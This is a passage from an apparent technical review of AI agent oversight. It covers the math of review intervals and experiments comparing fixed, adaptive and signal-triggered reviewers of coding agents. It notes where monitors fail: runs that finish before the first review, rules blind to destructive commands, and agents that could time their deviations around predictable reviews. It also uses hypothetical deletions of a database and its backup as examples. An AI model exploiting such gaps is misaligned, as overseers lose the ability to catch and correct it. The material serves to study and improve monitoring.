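| Every 20 turns | 10 turns | 25% | 100% |
| 10 quiet turns, then random | 12.5 turns | 25% | 82% |
| Gaps of 4 or 36 turns, equally likely | 16.4 turns | 22.5% | 60% |
| Fully random | 20 turns | 22% | 63% |

If the agent doesn't react to the schedule, the fixed interval is at least as good as random timing in every column. An agent that replaces a database driver because it has misread an error will do so whether or not it can predict the next review. Random timing is worthwhile only if the agent can tell when a review is due, for example by counting turns, and changes its behavior accordingly. The figures for the fixed interval would then be too optimistic, because the agent would avoid deviating shortly before a review.

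### The interval that minimises cost

More frequent reviews shorten the delay but take up the overseer's time. To find the best compromise, let each review cost *c*, let drift start at an average rate of *λ* per turn, and let it do damage *d* for every turn before a review catches it. With a perfect overseer, the reviews cost *c*/*k* per turn. Drift lasts *k*/2 turns on average, so it costs *λdk*/2 per turn. The total is

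*c*/*k* + *λdk*/2.

The first part falls as the interval grows and the second part rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

*k*\* = √(2*c*/(*λd*)).

If each review counts as a loss of 1, each turn of drift counts as a loss of 2, and drift starts once in 100 turns on average (*λ* = 0.01), the best interval between reviews is 10 turns. Reviews and drift then each add a loss of 0.1 per turn.

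This approximation works when drift is rare within any one interval. Nakagawa also gives the exact conditions. In this example, the best interval is 9.8 turns if the run ends when somebody catches the first drift, and 10.3 if work continues after each correction and the correction itself has no cost. He points out that the approximate formula has the same form as a classic rule for how often a shop should reorder stock, with ordering costs in place of review costs.

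Because of the square root, the interval doesn't have to be exact. In the example, reviewing every five turns or every 20 turns gives a total cost of 0.25 per turn, 25% more than the minimum of 0.2. An overseer whose estimate of *λ* is wrong by a factor of four would choose an interval wrong by a factor of two, which adds the same 25%. This tolerance is useful because nobody is likely to know *λ* accurately for a new task. A hundredfold error in *λ*, however, would raise the total cost to about five times the minimum.

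The term *c* should include only what the overseer avoids by reviewing less often, such as being interrupted and having to get back into the task. If the overseer reads each turn once, the total reading is the same for any interval and doesn't affect which interval is best. If the overseer rereads the whole record at each review, *c* grows during the run, and the best interval grows with the square root of *c*.

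Imperfect reviews call for shorter intervals. Replacing the average delay *k*/2 with *k*(1/*p* − 1/2) gives

*k*\* = √(2*cp*/((2 − *p*)*λd*)).

At *p* = 0.5, the best interval in the example falls from 10 turns to just under 6. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) gives the same relationship for equipment inspections that sometimes miss a failure.

The original model, which Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published in 1963, doesn't require a constant failure rate. As Kaio and Osaki describe it, a system's lifetime has a known distribution, and only an inspection can reveal that the system has failed. Each inspection is perfect, instantaneous and harmless. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan showed how to compute the sequence of inspection times with the lowest expected cost up to when the failure is detected. They choose a first inspection time, calculate each later one from those before it,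 and adjust the first until the sequence is well behaved.

When a system becomes more likely to fail as it ages, inspections usually get closer together. In one of Nakagawa's examples, the failure rate rises in proportion to age, and the first inspection comes after 206 units of time, followed by gaps of 102, 85 and 75. For an agent, the equivalent would be a risk of drift that rises during the run. Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, simplified the calculation by treating inspections as a continuous flow. In his solution, the best inspection frequency is proportional to the square root of the current failure rate, so the interval halves when the failure rate quadruples. For cases where the probability of failure is unknown, he also gives a minimax schedule, which limits the worst-case cost.

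These refinements may not matter much. Kaio and Osaki compared the optimal schedule with three simpler approximations on one example and found that the approximations cost at most 0.5% more. They recommended using whichever was convenient.

Kaio and Osaki showed that when the failure rate is constant but inspections are sometimes wrong, the first interval should be longer than all the later ones, which should be equal. This is because the system is known to be working at the start, but after an inspection that finds nothing wrong, it may already have failed without the inspector noticing.

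Cadence does the opposite, starting with a review after five turns and lengthening the interval after healthy work. This makes sense if some runs are more prone to drift than others, because a clean review is then evidence of a safer run. Suppose that half of all runs start to drift at a rate of 0.1 per turn and half at 0.001, and that the overseer can't tell which is which. With the average rate and the same costs as before, the formula gives a first interval of about four turns. If a perfect review finds no drift in the first 20 turns, the chance that the run is one of the risky ones falls from 50% to 11%, and the best interval rises to about nine turns. An adaptive interval therefore relies on an assumption about how runs differ, and later experiments on interval length can test that assumption only indirectly.

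Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, asked how often a person should check a process if they reset its controls after each look. His method, Bayesian preposterior analysis, estimates the value of an observation before anyone makes it. For each result they might see, the supervisor considers what they would do in response and how much the outcome would improve, then weights that improvement by the probability of the result. The abstract presents this as a general procedure for whatever payoff the supervisor wants to maximise. The method fits agents better than a model that assumes fixed damage per turn, because a review is useful only if it can change what happens next. On this account, a review would have no value if the overseer would let the agent continue whatever the record showed.

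People may not follow such a rule even if they have it. Sheridan and Rouse found that people in an experiment who chose how far ahead to predict a randomly varying signal tended to avoid long intervals when those were optimal. Human overseers might likewise check more often than is optimal under the cost formula, though predicting a signal is very different from reviewing an agent's work.

### Actions that cannot be undone

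The cost formula assumes that damage accumulates turn by turn, so that an earlier review always prevents some of it. Deleting the shared test database does all its damage at once. Suppose that the agent takes an irreversible action at an average rate of *μ* per turn and that each one costs *D*. If reviews come only afterwards and have no effect on later actions, the total cost per turn is

*c*/*k* + *μD*.

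The second part doesn't depend on *k*, so the formula gives the lowest total when the agent is never reviewed, however large *D* is. This result is absurd as a recommendation, but it follows from what the formula includes.

Periodic reviews can still help if visible drift comes before the action. If *M* turns pass between the start of the drift and the irreversible action, and *M* is less than *k*, a review falls between them with probability *M*/*k*, and a perfect overseer can then prevent the action. In the date-fixing example, the deletion comes three turns after the misunderstanding. With reviews every 20 turns and the drift equally likely to start at any turn, the overseer would have a 15% chance of stepping in. They would have to review every three turns to be certain of catching the drift in time, and even then they couldn't prevent a deletion that came without warning.

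Backups make an action reversible for a while. If a backup of the database exists for 50 turns after the deletion, a perfect overseer who reviews at least every 50 turns can always recover the data. The review interval should then be no longer than the recovery period, even if the cost formula gives a longer one. If the agent can delete the backup too, this limit no longer protects the data.

The alternative is to review the action before it runs. If a proposed action is harmful with probability *q*, and the overseer recognises a harmful one with probability *p*, the review prevents an average loss of *qpD*. It is worth doing when

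*qpD* > *c*.

If deleting the wrong data is 10,000 times as bad as having to do one review, and the overseer recognises 90% of harmful requests, reviewing every deletion is worthwhile as long as more than one in 9,000 would be harmful. Reading a file does almost no damage, so the same calculation would rarely justify a review. A fuller version would include the harm done by blocking harmless actions. The decision model for user confirmations, discussed with later experiments, also accounts for the user's time.

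This rule requires review for a type of action, regardless of how many turns have passed since the last review. Jarmak describes a similar arrangement for giving coding agents more autonomy. An agent's authority grows one step at a time within a defined class of actions, and good performance in one class doesn't count as evidence for another. A minimum set of actions always needs approval. Unlike an adaptive interval, this arrangement would not let an agent delete a database unreviewed because it had completed 200 healthy turns of editing code.

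A review before the act depends more heavily on the overseer's accuracy. With lasting drift, an overseer who catches half of the cases can catch a missed one at the next review, and the delay wastes time. With a deletion, the same overseer has only one chance and would let half of the harmful requests through. The designer also has to know in advance which actions need approval. If the agent can erase the same data through a script that the approval rule doesn't cover, the command runs without review.

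## Experiments that vary a fixed review interval

The formulas for choosing an interval require a drift rate and a catch rate, and an overseer rarely knows either. An experiment can avoid estimating them by running the same tasks at several intervals and counting the successes. Few researchers have done this. The Cadence paper reports the most detailed tests, and a study of question answering reports smaller ones. These tests all measure whether the agent completed its task, so they show the effect of detection delay only indirectly.

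### Where the five-turn interval comes from

Many systems review an agent every five turns. In 2025, *When Agents Go Astray* introduced SWE-PRM, a reviewing model for coding agents that used this interval. Liu and colleagues set their own periodic reviewer to five turns to match SWE-PRM, and Wang, Ye and colleagues centred their tests on five because earlier systems commonly used it. Using the same interval makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't show that five turns is a good choice.

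SWE-PRM's reviewer looks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeated steps, a misunderstood problem or poor checking of the result. It gives evidence and a correction for each error it finds, then rates the run as on track, needing correction or needing critical intervention. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, reused these categories to train small reviewers that advise larger coding agents. They also told the reviewer to assume the agent is on track unless there is clear evidence of a problem, because unnecessary advice can make an agent second-guess itself and loop.

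They ran their reviewers every five and every ten turns on 500 software faults. The main results give only the higher-scoring interval for each pairing of agent and reviewer, so they don't show whether five or ten turns is better. This also slightly inflates the scores of the reviewed runs, which had two chances to do well. Even with this advantage, one untrained reviewer lowered the success rate of the agent GPT-OSS-120B from 20.4% to 16.8%. A trained reviewer of the same size raised it to 34.8%.

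Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, saw a similar reversal with the interval fixed at five turns. On 49 test faults, an untrained adviser made Gemini 2.5 Flash faster but cut its success rate from 61.2% to 52.6%. A trained adviser kept most of the speed gain and brought the success rate back to 61.2%. Whether a five-turn review helps or harms depends heavily on the reviewer, so a result for one interval may not hold with a different reviewer.

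### From three turns to fifteen

In their first study, Wang, Ye and colleagues used a reviewer that could only give advice. The agent, GPT-5-mini, worked on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects. The reviewer was GPT-5.2, a stronger model. At each review, it read the problem description and the agent's recent turns, and its advice was added to the agent's context.

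Without a reviewer, the agent had solved 145 of the tasks and failed 155. The researchers reran all 300 with a review every 3, 5, 9 or 15 turns. Among the tasks the agent had failed, success fell from 23.87% (37 tasks) with a review every three turns to 14.19% (22 tasks) with one every 15. Among those it had solved, success was at least 88.28% at every interval. Token use also fell as the interval lengthened, from an average of 0.70 million per task at three turns to 0.49 million at 15 for the tasks the agent had failed, and from 0.45 million to 0.30 million for those it had solved. The researchers concluded that no single interval suits every run, because only runs that are going badly need frequent reviews.

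The main weakness of this study is that it grouped tasks by whether the agent solved them in a single earlier run. An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose that the agent always solves 115 of the tasks, never solves 125, and solves the other 60 half the time. On average, the first run would solve 145 tasks and fail 155, as in the study. A second run, also without a reviewer, would solve 15 of the tasks that the first had failed (9.7%) and fail 15 of those it had solved, leaving a success rate of 89.7% in that group. The three-way split is invented, but the resulting rates are fairly close to the real results at 15 turns. Without a second unreviewed run for comparison, we can't tell how many of the 22 rescued tasks the reviews helped to solve.

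Gandhi and colleagues noticed that small early differences, such as reading a different part of a file, could make two runs diverge. To reduce this noise, they started every reviewed run with the same first five or ten turns as the unreviewed one.

Luck in the grouping affects every interval equally, so it doesn't explain the decline of 15 tasks as the interval grew from three turns to 15. Treating the two sets of runs as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 18 percentage points for the difference. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. It may have been smaller across all 300 tasks, because the two groups' results moved in opposite directions as the interval grew.

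The runs were also short. GPT-5-mini took 22.9 turns on average without a reviewer, so a 15-turn interval gave a typical run one review and many runs none. The study therefore partly compares frequent review with almost no review.

Frequent reviews also give the agent more help from a stronger model. Gandhi and colleagues measured this on about 50 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer. When the reviewer could suggest specific code, the agent copied more than 30% of its submitted lines from the advice in 23 of 50 tasks at a five-turn interval and in 10 of 49 at ten turns. When the reviewer could give only general guidance, this happened in one task at five turns and in none at ten. Some of the benefit of a short interval may therefore come from the reviewer doing the agent's work rather than catching mistakes sooner. Wang, Ye and colleagues argue that their reviewer does more than attempt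 the original problem again, since it judges a short stretch of the agent's work, but they acknowledge that it has to be capable.

### Three, five and seven turns

The main comparison used a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.2 again as the reviewer. The agent ran in two harnesses. In mini-swe-agent, it did everything through shell commands and had up to 150 turns. In Moatless, it had 11 structured tools and up to 50 turns. The fixed-interval reviewers in the table could only advise the agent. The token counts include both models.

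| Harness | Review schedule | Success | Tokens per task | Reviewer calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | None | 17.00% | 1.42 million | – |
| | Every 3 turns | 33.33% | 2.38 million | 20.8 |
| | Every 5 turns | 34.00% | 1.75 million | 10.1 |
| | Every 7 turns | 26.33% | 1.33 million | 6.0 |
| | Cadence (adaptive) | 42.33% | 1.03 million | 5.9 |
| Moatless | None | 24.00% | 0.32 million | – |
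| | Every 3 turns | 33.00% | 0.48 million | 9.1 |
| | Every 5 turns | 30.67% | 0.39 million | 4.6 |
| | Every 7 turns | 31.00% | 0.42 million | 3.5 |
| | Cadence (adaptive) | 39.67% | 0.48 million | 4.0 |

On mini-swe-agent, reviewing every three turns took twice as many calls as reviewing every five and used 36% more tokens, yet the agent solved two fewer tasks. Part of the increase came from longer runs, which averaged 68.9 turns at the three-turn interval and 58.2 at the five-turn interval. With reviews every seven turns, the agent solved 23 fewer tasks than with reviews every five. On Moatless, it solved one more task at seven turns than at five, and the totals for all three intervals were within seven tasks of each other. An interval tuned on one harness may therefore be a poor choice for another, even with the same agent, reviewer and tasks.

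Cadence had the highest success rate on both harnesses, and its lead over every fixed interval was statistically significant. But Cadence differs from the fixed intervals in two ways, because it adapts its interval and can also reject an action before it runs.

### How Cadence sets its interval

Cadence's review interval starts at five turns. It grows by two, up to a maximum of 20, after each review that lets the agent continue, and returns to five after a rejected action. When a review is due, the harness holds the proposed action while the reviewer reads it along with the problem description, the reviewer's own recent guidance and the turns since the last review. The reviewer rejects the action if the agent is stuck, is repeating a failed approach or is about to make things worse, and the agent then uses the reviewer's guidance to produce a replacement. Otherwise, the action runs and the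 guidance is added to the agent's context.

As written, the algorithm doesn't review the replacement before it runs, and the next review comes five turns later. The reviewer also gives advice every time, even when it finds nothing wrong.

If the reviewer never rejects an action, the interval reaches its cap of 20 only after the eighth review, at turn 96. Few runs got that far, and the cap applied to 1.7% of reviews. A 150-turn run with no rejections would have ten reviews, compared with 30 at a fixed interval of five.

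### What the adaptive interval adds

Wang, Ye and colleagues gave the fixed-interval reviewers the same power to reject actions, to isolate the effect of the schedule. They ran this test on mini-swe-agent with the same two models.

| Schedule, with rejection allowed | Success | Tokens per task | Reviewer calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 turns | 45.67% | 1.18 million | 12.45 |
| Every 5 turns | 42.00% | 1.20 million | 8.03 |
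| Adaptive | 42.33% | 1.03 million | 5.90 |
| Every 7 turns | 33.33% | 1.03 million | 5.07 |

When the reviewer could reject, the agent solved 126 tasks with a fixed five-turn interval and 127 with Cadence's adaptive interval. In the main comparison, it solved 102 with a five-turn reviewer that could only advise. Almost all of Cadence's 25-task lead over that reviewer therefore came from how it intervenes, which includes both the power to reject and different instructions to the reviewer. The same change in intervention added 37 tasks at a three-turn interval and 21 at a seven-turn interval.

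Another variant supports this reading. When the reviewer on the adaptive schedule could only give advice, the agent completed 35.00% of tasks, only three tasks more than with an advice-only reviewer every five turns. Two experts also read the successful Cadence runs from the main comparison and found that an intervention had probably prevented a failure in 112 of them. In 88 of those runs, the decisive step was rejecting an action.

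The adaptive interval mainly saves reviewer calls and tokens. It matched the success rate of a fixed five-turn interval with 27% fewer calls and 15% fewer tokens. It also needed fewer than half the calls of the three-turn schedule, which solved ten more tasks. The ten-task difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.24), but this doesn't show that the two schedules are equally good. Given the test the researchers used, these figures imply that the schedules gave different results on roughly 60 tasks. The true difference could plausibly range from about eight percentage points in favour of the three-turn schedule to two in favour of the adaptive one. An overseer who cares much more about avoiding failures than saving tokens would have reason to choose three turns.

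The strongest evidence for adapting the interval is the comparison with a fixed interval of seven turns. The adaptive schedule solved 27 more tasks with almost the same number of tokens and slightly more calls. Wang, Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the timing of reviews matters when the budget is fixed. The result also fits the assumption behind lengthening the interval, that a clean review is a sign of a safer run.

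Another possible explanation is that much of the adaptive schedule's gain comes from its early first review, which is at turn 5, two turns earlier than in the fixed seven-turn schedule. When the researchers made the adaptive interval start at seven turns, its success rate fell to 36.00%, not far above the fixed schedule's 33.33%. The test lacked a useful control, a schedule that always reviewed at turns 5, 12, 21 and so on, whatever the reviewer found.

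It is also unclear why an interval of seven turns did so much worse than one of five. The drop was about eight points both with and without rejection, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. Yet the formula for the optimal interval predicts that such a small change would matter little, and on Moatless it had little effect.

Success fell from 42.33% to 37.00% when the interval grew by four turns after each clean review instead of two, and to 34.00% when it grew by six. Wang, Ye and colleagues describe Cadence as robust because even at this lowest result it matches the best advice-only fixed interval and uses 45% fewer tokens. But at that setting Cadence no longer has a higher success rate than the fixed interval. The standard setting was the best of the five they tried on these 300 tasks, so its score may include some luck.

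The choice of reviewer had a similar effect. Under the same adaptive schedule, the success rate was 42.33% when GPT-5.2 was the reviewer, 37.33% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33.33% with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The case for Cadence is weaker for GPT-5-mini, the agent in the first study. Cadence raised its success rate on mini-swe-agent from 48.33% to 53.00%, or 159 tasks. In the first study, the advice-only reviewer at three turns rescued 37 tasks and kept at least 128 of those already solved, for a total of at least 165 with the same agent, reviewer and tasks. The six-task difference could easily be chance, but the comparison doesn't show that adapting the interval or rejecting actions helped this agent solve more tasks. Cadence again used fewer tokens, at 0.46 million per task compared with about 0.58 million.

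### Runs that end before the first review

Any schedule that counts turns can miss a short run. Wang, Ye and colleagues analysed 284 failures from the main Cadence runs, excluding those where the agent ran out of turns. In 23 of them (8.1%), the agent finished before the first review. All 23 were on Moatless, where the agent can make several tool calls in one turn and so do a lot of work in four turns. These 23 runs make up at least an eighth of the failures on that harness.

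The researchers suggest counting tool calls as well as turns. Reviewing every final submission would also cover these runs, and one of their successful cases shows why this could help. The agent had to make Django, a web framework, clear a database record's identifier after deleting the record. It changed the standard deletion code, but records with no dependencies are deleted through a separate, faster route. A review happened to be due when the agent proposed to submit its work. The reviewer rejected the submission and told the agent to fix the faster route, which solved the task. If the review had come one turn earlier, the agent could have submitted the wrong fix without another check.

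In the other 261 failures, at least one review took place. The researchers blamed 141 of them on a wrong diagnosis or poor guidance from the reviewer, and 120 on the agent, nearly always because it followed good guidance only in part. The 8.1% figure counts only failed runs that had no review at all. It does not measure how often bad timing caused a failure, because the researchers had no separate category for correct reviews that came too late.

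### A single review at different turns

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, tested timing more directly by allowing one review per run and varying the turn when it happened. Their agents answered questions that require combining facts from several passages. A small trained reviewer gave advice at the chosen turn if the run lasted that long. Each success rate averages eight attempts at each of 200 questions, with a standard error of about two points.

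| Agent | Review at turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.12% | 17.75% | 30.88% | 33.69% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.44% | 35.44% | 41.50% | 36.38% |

For the smaller agent, moving the review from turn 3 to turn 4 raised success by 13 points. A second version of the reviewer, trained with more attempts per piece of advice, also did worst at turn 3 with both agents. The best turn was turn 5 for the smaller agent and turn 4 for the larger one.

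These differences make the Cadence results harder to interpret, because changing the interval also changes which turns the reviewer sees. A three-turn schedule reviews turns 3 and 6, while a five-turn schedule reviews turn 5. If advice helps much more at some turns than at others, one interval can beat another because of the turns it happens to include rather than its length.

Polezhaev and colleagues could explain some effects of timing. In simulated airline customer service, advice at turn 2 could stop the agent from pursuing the wrong database entry, but by turn 3 the agent might already have committed to it. They found other differences harder to explain from the records.

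They also compared reviewing the agent at a fixed turn with letting it decide when to ask for its one review. In four comparisons that they selected because the fixed turn had done better, it scored about one to seven points higher. The two largest differences were for Qwen3.8-27B searching Wikipedia. With one reviewer, the agent scored 25.94% when reviewed at turn 4 and 19.06% when it chose the turn itself. With another, it scored 25.69% when reviewed at turn 3 and 20.94% when it chose. These cases show that a fixed turn can do better, but not how often it does. The same agent had scored 26.69% with no reviewer in the main experiment, so even the fixed turns may not have helped it. In that experiment, the researchers let agents request their own reviews, which avoids having to find a good turn for every agent and task.

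Agents may not ask for a review, however. Asawa and colleagues also gave agents a tool for requesting advice, but frontier models rarely used it. The agents in the question-answering study did use theirs, usually once per run, but they had been told that the reviewer was very important and encouraged to consult it at least once. Even an agent that is willing to ask for help must first suspect a problem. The agent in the date-fixing run blamed the database driver for its error, so it would have had little reason to request a review.

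## Experiments in which a warning sign sets off the review

Signal-triggered review checks every turn for warning signs and runs a separate review only when it finds one. The check has to use little compute because it runs every turn, while the occasional review can use much more. In the systems researchers have tested, the checks range from hand-written rules to measurements of a model's internal activity. The reviewer may never see mistakes that the check can't detect.

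### How LivePlan decides when to call a reviewer

LivePlan runs inside SWE-agent, a harness whose instructions tell a coding agent to find the faulty code, reproduce the bug, repair it and test the repair. When the agent proposes an action, LivePlan holds it and provisionally adds it to two records of the run. One is a graph that links the agent's thoughts and actions in order, so a return to an earlier action forms a loop. The other is a sequence of phases, with each action labeled as navigation, reproduction, patching or validation.

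Ten fixed rules then check these records. Five cover skipped phases and loops: repairing code before locating the fault, finishing without a repair, submitting without testing, and looping in either thoughts or actions. The other five cover repeating an action and spending more than seven turns in a row in any one of the four phases. Liu and colleagues chose seven after measuring runs without a reviewer. In those runs, the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 turns when the agent solved the task and 7.61 when it didn't. These averages are close, so the limit will probably flag some runs that would have succeeded and miss some that would fail.

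If no rule fires, the action runs without review. If a rule fires, LivePlan selects a standard message for that problem. When at least five turns have passed since the last specific advice, LivePlan also calls a second model, the adviser. The adviser reads the bug report, the turns since the last warning, its own latest advice and the standard message, and recommends only the next step. For a skipped phase or a loop, LivePlan rejects the action, up to five times in a row, and the agent has to propose another. For milder problems, the action runs and the agent receives the advice with the result.

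The rules run in a few milliseconds, and the adviser adds between one and six cents per task. But the rules aren't very selective. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks described below, LivePlan intervened in 94% of runs with two of the three agents and in 83% with the third. LivePlan saved reviews by intervening less often within each run, averaging between 1.5 and 3 interventions, compared with 3 to 7 for a review every five turns.

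In the date-fixing run, LivePlan would step in at turn 29, six turns after the mistake, when the agent tries the failed installation command again. The warning would come before the repeated command ran. If the driver had installed on the first attempt, the next warning might have come only after more than seven turns of editing database code, and it would have been about the number of edits. An agent that deleted the shared test database at turn 26 would have received no warning, because none of the ten rules checks what a command destroys.

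*Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system with a similar division of labour but different signals. A filter calls a supervising model when a tool returns an error, an agent repeats itself or a tool's output is very long. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and other tools, the supervisor cut token use by 29.68% and left the success rate at 50.91%. The supervisor could also approve repetitive work that was making progress, so a false alarm didn't have to change what the agent was doing. These signals are better for detecting waste than mistakes, since a wrong answer from a tool call with a short output and no error triggers none of them.

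### LivePlan against a review every five turns

To test the rules, Liu and colleagues removed them from LivePlan and called the same adviser every five turns instead. They used this version as a stand-in for SWE-PRM, which had no code they could run. The tests covered 264 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of bug fixes and other changes that is harder than the older SWE-bench sets. GPT-5.2-Codex advised the first two agents in the table, and MiniMax-M3 advised the third. The last two columns count tasks the agent solved in an earlier run without review but failed with review.

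| Agent | Success, no review | Every 5 turns | LivePlan | Lost with review every 5 turns | Lost with LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.76% | 28.79% | 34.09% | 16 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.17% | 26.14% | 28.41% | 11 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.54% | 57.95% | 17 | 7 |

LivePlan solved 14, 6 and 9 more tasks than the five-turn reviewer with the three agents. Across all three, LivePlan rescued 92 tasks that had failed without review, slightly fewer than the five-turn reviewer's 99. It came out ahead because it lost only 11 tasks that had been solved without review, while the five-turn reviewer lost 44. After reading the runs, Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to misleading advice, which an adviser has more chances to give when it has to comment every five turns.

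Some of those losses would have happened anyway. When Liu and colleagues ran the agents without a reviewer a second time, the outcome changed on 42, 51 and 30 of the 264 tasks. On the tasks where the outcome stayed the same, LivePlan's lead shrank from 14, 6 and 9 tasks to 7, 1 and 5. The methods kept the same ranking, which the researchers take as evidence that the result is robust. But more than half of the combined lead came from tasks where the unreviewed agent's outcome changed between runs, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash almost none of the lead remained.

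LivePlan and the five-turn version also differ in more than timing. LivePlan can reject an action, while the five-turn version has no rules for deciding which actions to reject. In the Cadence experiments, how the reviewer intervened accounted for most of the gain over fixed-interval advice, and it may have contributed here too.

Good timing without good advice led to lower success rates than the five-turn reviewer's in all three comparisons. When LivePlan kept its rules but could send only the standard messages, its success rates were 25.00%, 18.94% and 54.17%.

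Liu and colleagues' example of late advice, described earlier, shows how a fixed interval can prolong a reviewer's mistake. The reviewer wrongly told the agent at step 10 to keep exploring and could not correct that advice until after step 15, by which time the agent had decided to submit. An accurate review at step 10 would have avoided the problem on the same schedule. LivePlan's rule against finishing without a repair would probably have blocked the submission.

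A long stretch in one phase is harder to interpret. Without a reviewer, DeepSeek-V3 got stuck on one task writing test scripts that failed for unrelated reasons, and ended at turn 55 without a solution. With LivePlan, a warning about prolonged testing came at turn 22. The adviser sent the agent back to the main code, and it submitted a correct repair at turn 33.

On another task, LivePlan warned MiniMax-M2.5 at turn 14 that it had spent too long reading code. The adviser identified all five parts of the repair, but the agent carried out only some of them, later reversed one, and failed the task. Without LivePlan, the same agent had read until turn 24 and then solved the task. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent's inability to follow correct guidance. The run without LivePlan suggests that the agent also needed the ten extra turns of reading, and no rule based on the number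 of turns could have detected that need.

### Why the Cadence tests gave a different result

In their main comparison, Wang, Ye and colleagues found that whether LivePlan beat advice every five turns depended on the harness. On mini-swe-agent, the agent solved 26.67% of tasks with LivePlan and 34.00% with advice every five turns. On Moatless, it solved 35.33% with LivePlan and 30.67% with advice every five turns. They also found that 35 of 152 failed tasks never set off a LivePlan rule.

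The models and tasks were the same on both harnesses, so they can't explain the reversal. Chance might explain part of it. If we treat the runs as independent samples, the 22-task difference on mini-swe-agent is of borderline statistical significance, and the 14-task difference on Moatless is well short of significant. The 12-point swing between the harnesses is less likely to be due to chance.

The agent's tools are a plausible explanation. LivePlan must sort each action into a phase before it can apply its rules. On Moatless, the agent's choice of structured tool shows much of what it is doing. But on mini-swe-agent, a single shell command can search for a file, edit it and run a test. If LivePlan puts such a command in the wrong phase, it can overlook a missing test or warn that a test is missing when the agent ran one. A language model that reads the recent turns doesn't depend on this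 sorting. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

Run length may also matter. The five-turn reviewer gave advice about ten times per task on mini-swe-agent, where fixed intervals won, and fewer than five times on Moatless. The agent therefore received much more help from a stronger model on mini-swe-agent.

LivePlan was better suited to SWE-agent, the harness in its own study, than to Moatless. SWE-agent's instructions prescribe the same phases that LivePlan's rules check, and Liu and colleagues took the limit of seven turns from SWE-agent runs. Seven turns could cover a very different amount of work on Moatless, where one turn can contain several tool calls. Each team also had to build its own version of the competing approach, and its own system came first in its tests.

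For the one agent that both teams used, however, the results conflict less than the headline figures do. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on SWE-agent, LivePlan led the five-turn reviewer by six tasks, or by one when only tasks with stable outcomes are counted. This near-tie falls between the results for the two harnesses in the Cadence study.

The 35 silent failures (23% of the 152 failures) are a more basic problem for rule-based triggers, because LivePlan would not have called its adviser in any of them, however capable the adviser was. An agent can locate some code, edit it, run a test and submit in the prescribed order while repairing the wrong thing. A review at a fixed interval or on submission would have given somebody a chance to notice the mistake.

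### Judging every action with a small model

A trained model can look for problems that no written rule covers. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiSentinel, a small language model that reads the task, the history and the proposed action at every turn. It can let the action run, reject it with a suggested correction, or pause the agent to ask a person for missing information or permission. Its larger version has 1.7 billion parameters, compared with about 30 billion for the main agent in the tests.

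HiSentinel has to judge an action before its result is known, so the researchers used hindsight to train it. They collected 6,923 decision points from recorded runs, and GPT-5.5 labelled each one after seeing what happened next. A larger teacher model, which could also see the recorded outcome, then guided HiSentinel's training, while HiSentinel saw only the history and the proposed action. Even with hindsight, GPT-5.5 called for intervention too readily. People checked 2,252 of the points where it had called for one and rejected 25.3%, often because the agent had already noticed the problem or could recover without help.

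With HiSentinel, Qwen3-Coder solved 22 of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 15 without it. It solved eight tasks that it had failed without HiSentinel and failed one that it had solved. Zhao and colleagues rated the advice given in HiSentinel's 242 interventions, using only the information available when each was made. They classed 109 as beneficial, 106 as neutral and 27 as harmful, but most of the beneficial interventions did not decide the outcome of a task.

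The researchers also ran SWE-PRM's five-turn method on the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. Only three of its 284 interventions were beneficial, and the agent solved just 10 tasks. This doesn't show that a five-turn interval is a bad choice, because the small model had no special training, while most of the other five-turn experiments used strong or specially trained reviewers. A fairer comparison for HiSentinel is the same untrained model checking every action. In that test, the model intervened only 24 times and the agent solved 16 tasks, so checking every action helped very little without training.

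Results on 50 tasks can also shift after a small change to the system. To save computation, Zhao and colleagues tried storing HiSentinel's calculations from one turn to the next. This changed only 13 of 896 decisions checked with identical input, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18.

Two versions of HiSentinel trained with less hindsight raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the actions that needed intervention. The agent solved 17 tasks with one version and 18 with the other. Zhao and colleagues argue that a missed intervention does more harm than a false alarm, because a capable agent can sometimes recognise unnecessary advice and carry on. Gandhi and colleagues took the opposite position when they told their reviewer to assume that the agent was on track. The right view probably depends on how readily the agent follows bad advice.

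HiSentinel has a modest ability to detect errors in unfamiliar data. On a separate collection of failed coding runs, it identified the exact turn of the earliest decisive error 9.8% of the time. When classifying programming agents' behavior as safe or unsafe, it had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. It is also trained to treat an action as acceptable unless there is enough evidence that stopping it would make the agent more likely to complete the task, so it could allow a deletion that breaks a rule without hindering the task.

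### When the agent asks for a review

The agent can also trigger a review itself. In the system that Yu and colleagues built, an agent that judges itself to be stuck can request a rollback, and the reviewer then decides whether to restore a saved state. Reviews also happen when an adaptive interval runs out, by default after four to eight turns. The researchers tested these triggers separately on about 270 simulated science experiments, using DeepSeek-V3 as both agent and reviewer.

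| What triggers a review | Success | Reviews per task | Rollbacks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent requests and adaptive interval | 76.75% | 7.08 | 0.92 |
| Fixed interval only | 74.54% | 6.05 | 0.51 |
| Agent requests only | 73.43% | 3.68 | 0.86 |
| Adaptive interval only | 72.32% | 6.13 | 0.54 |
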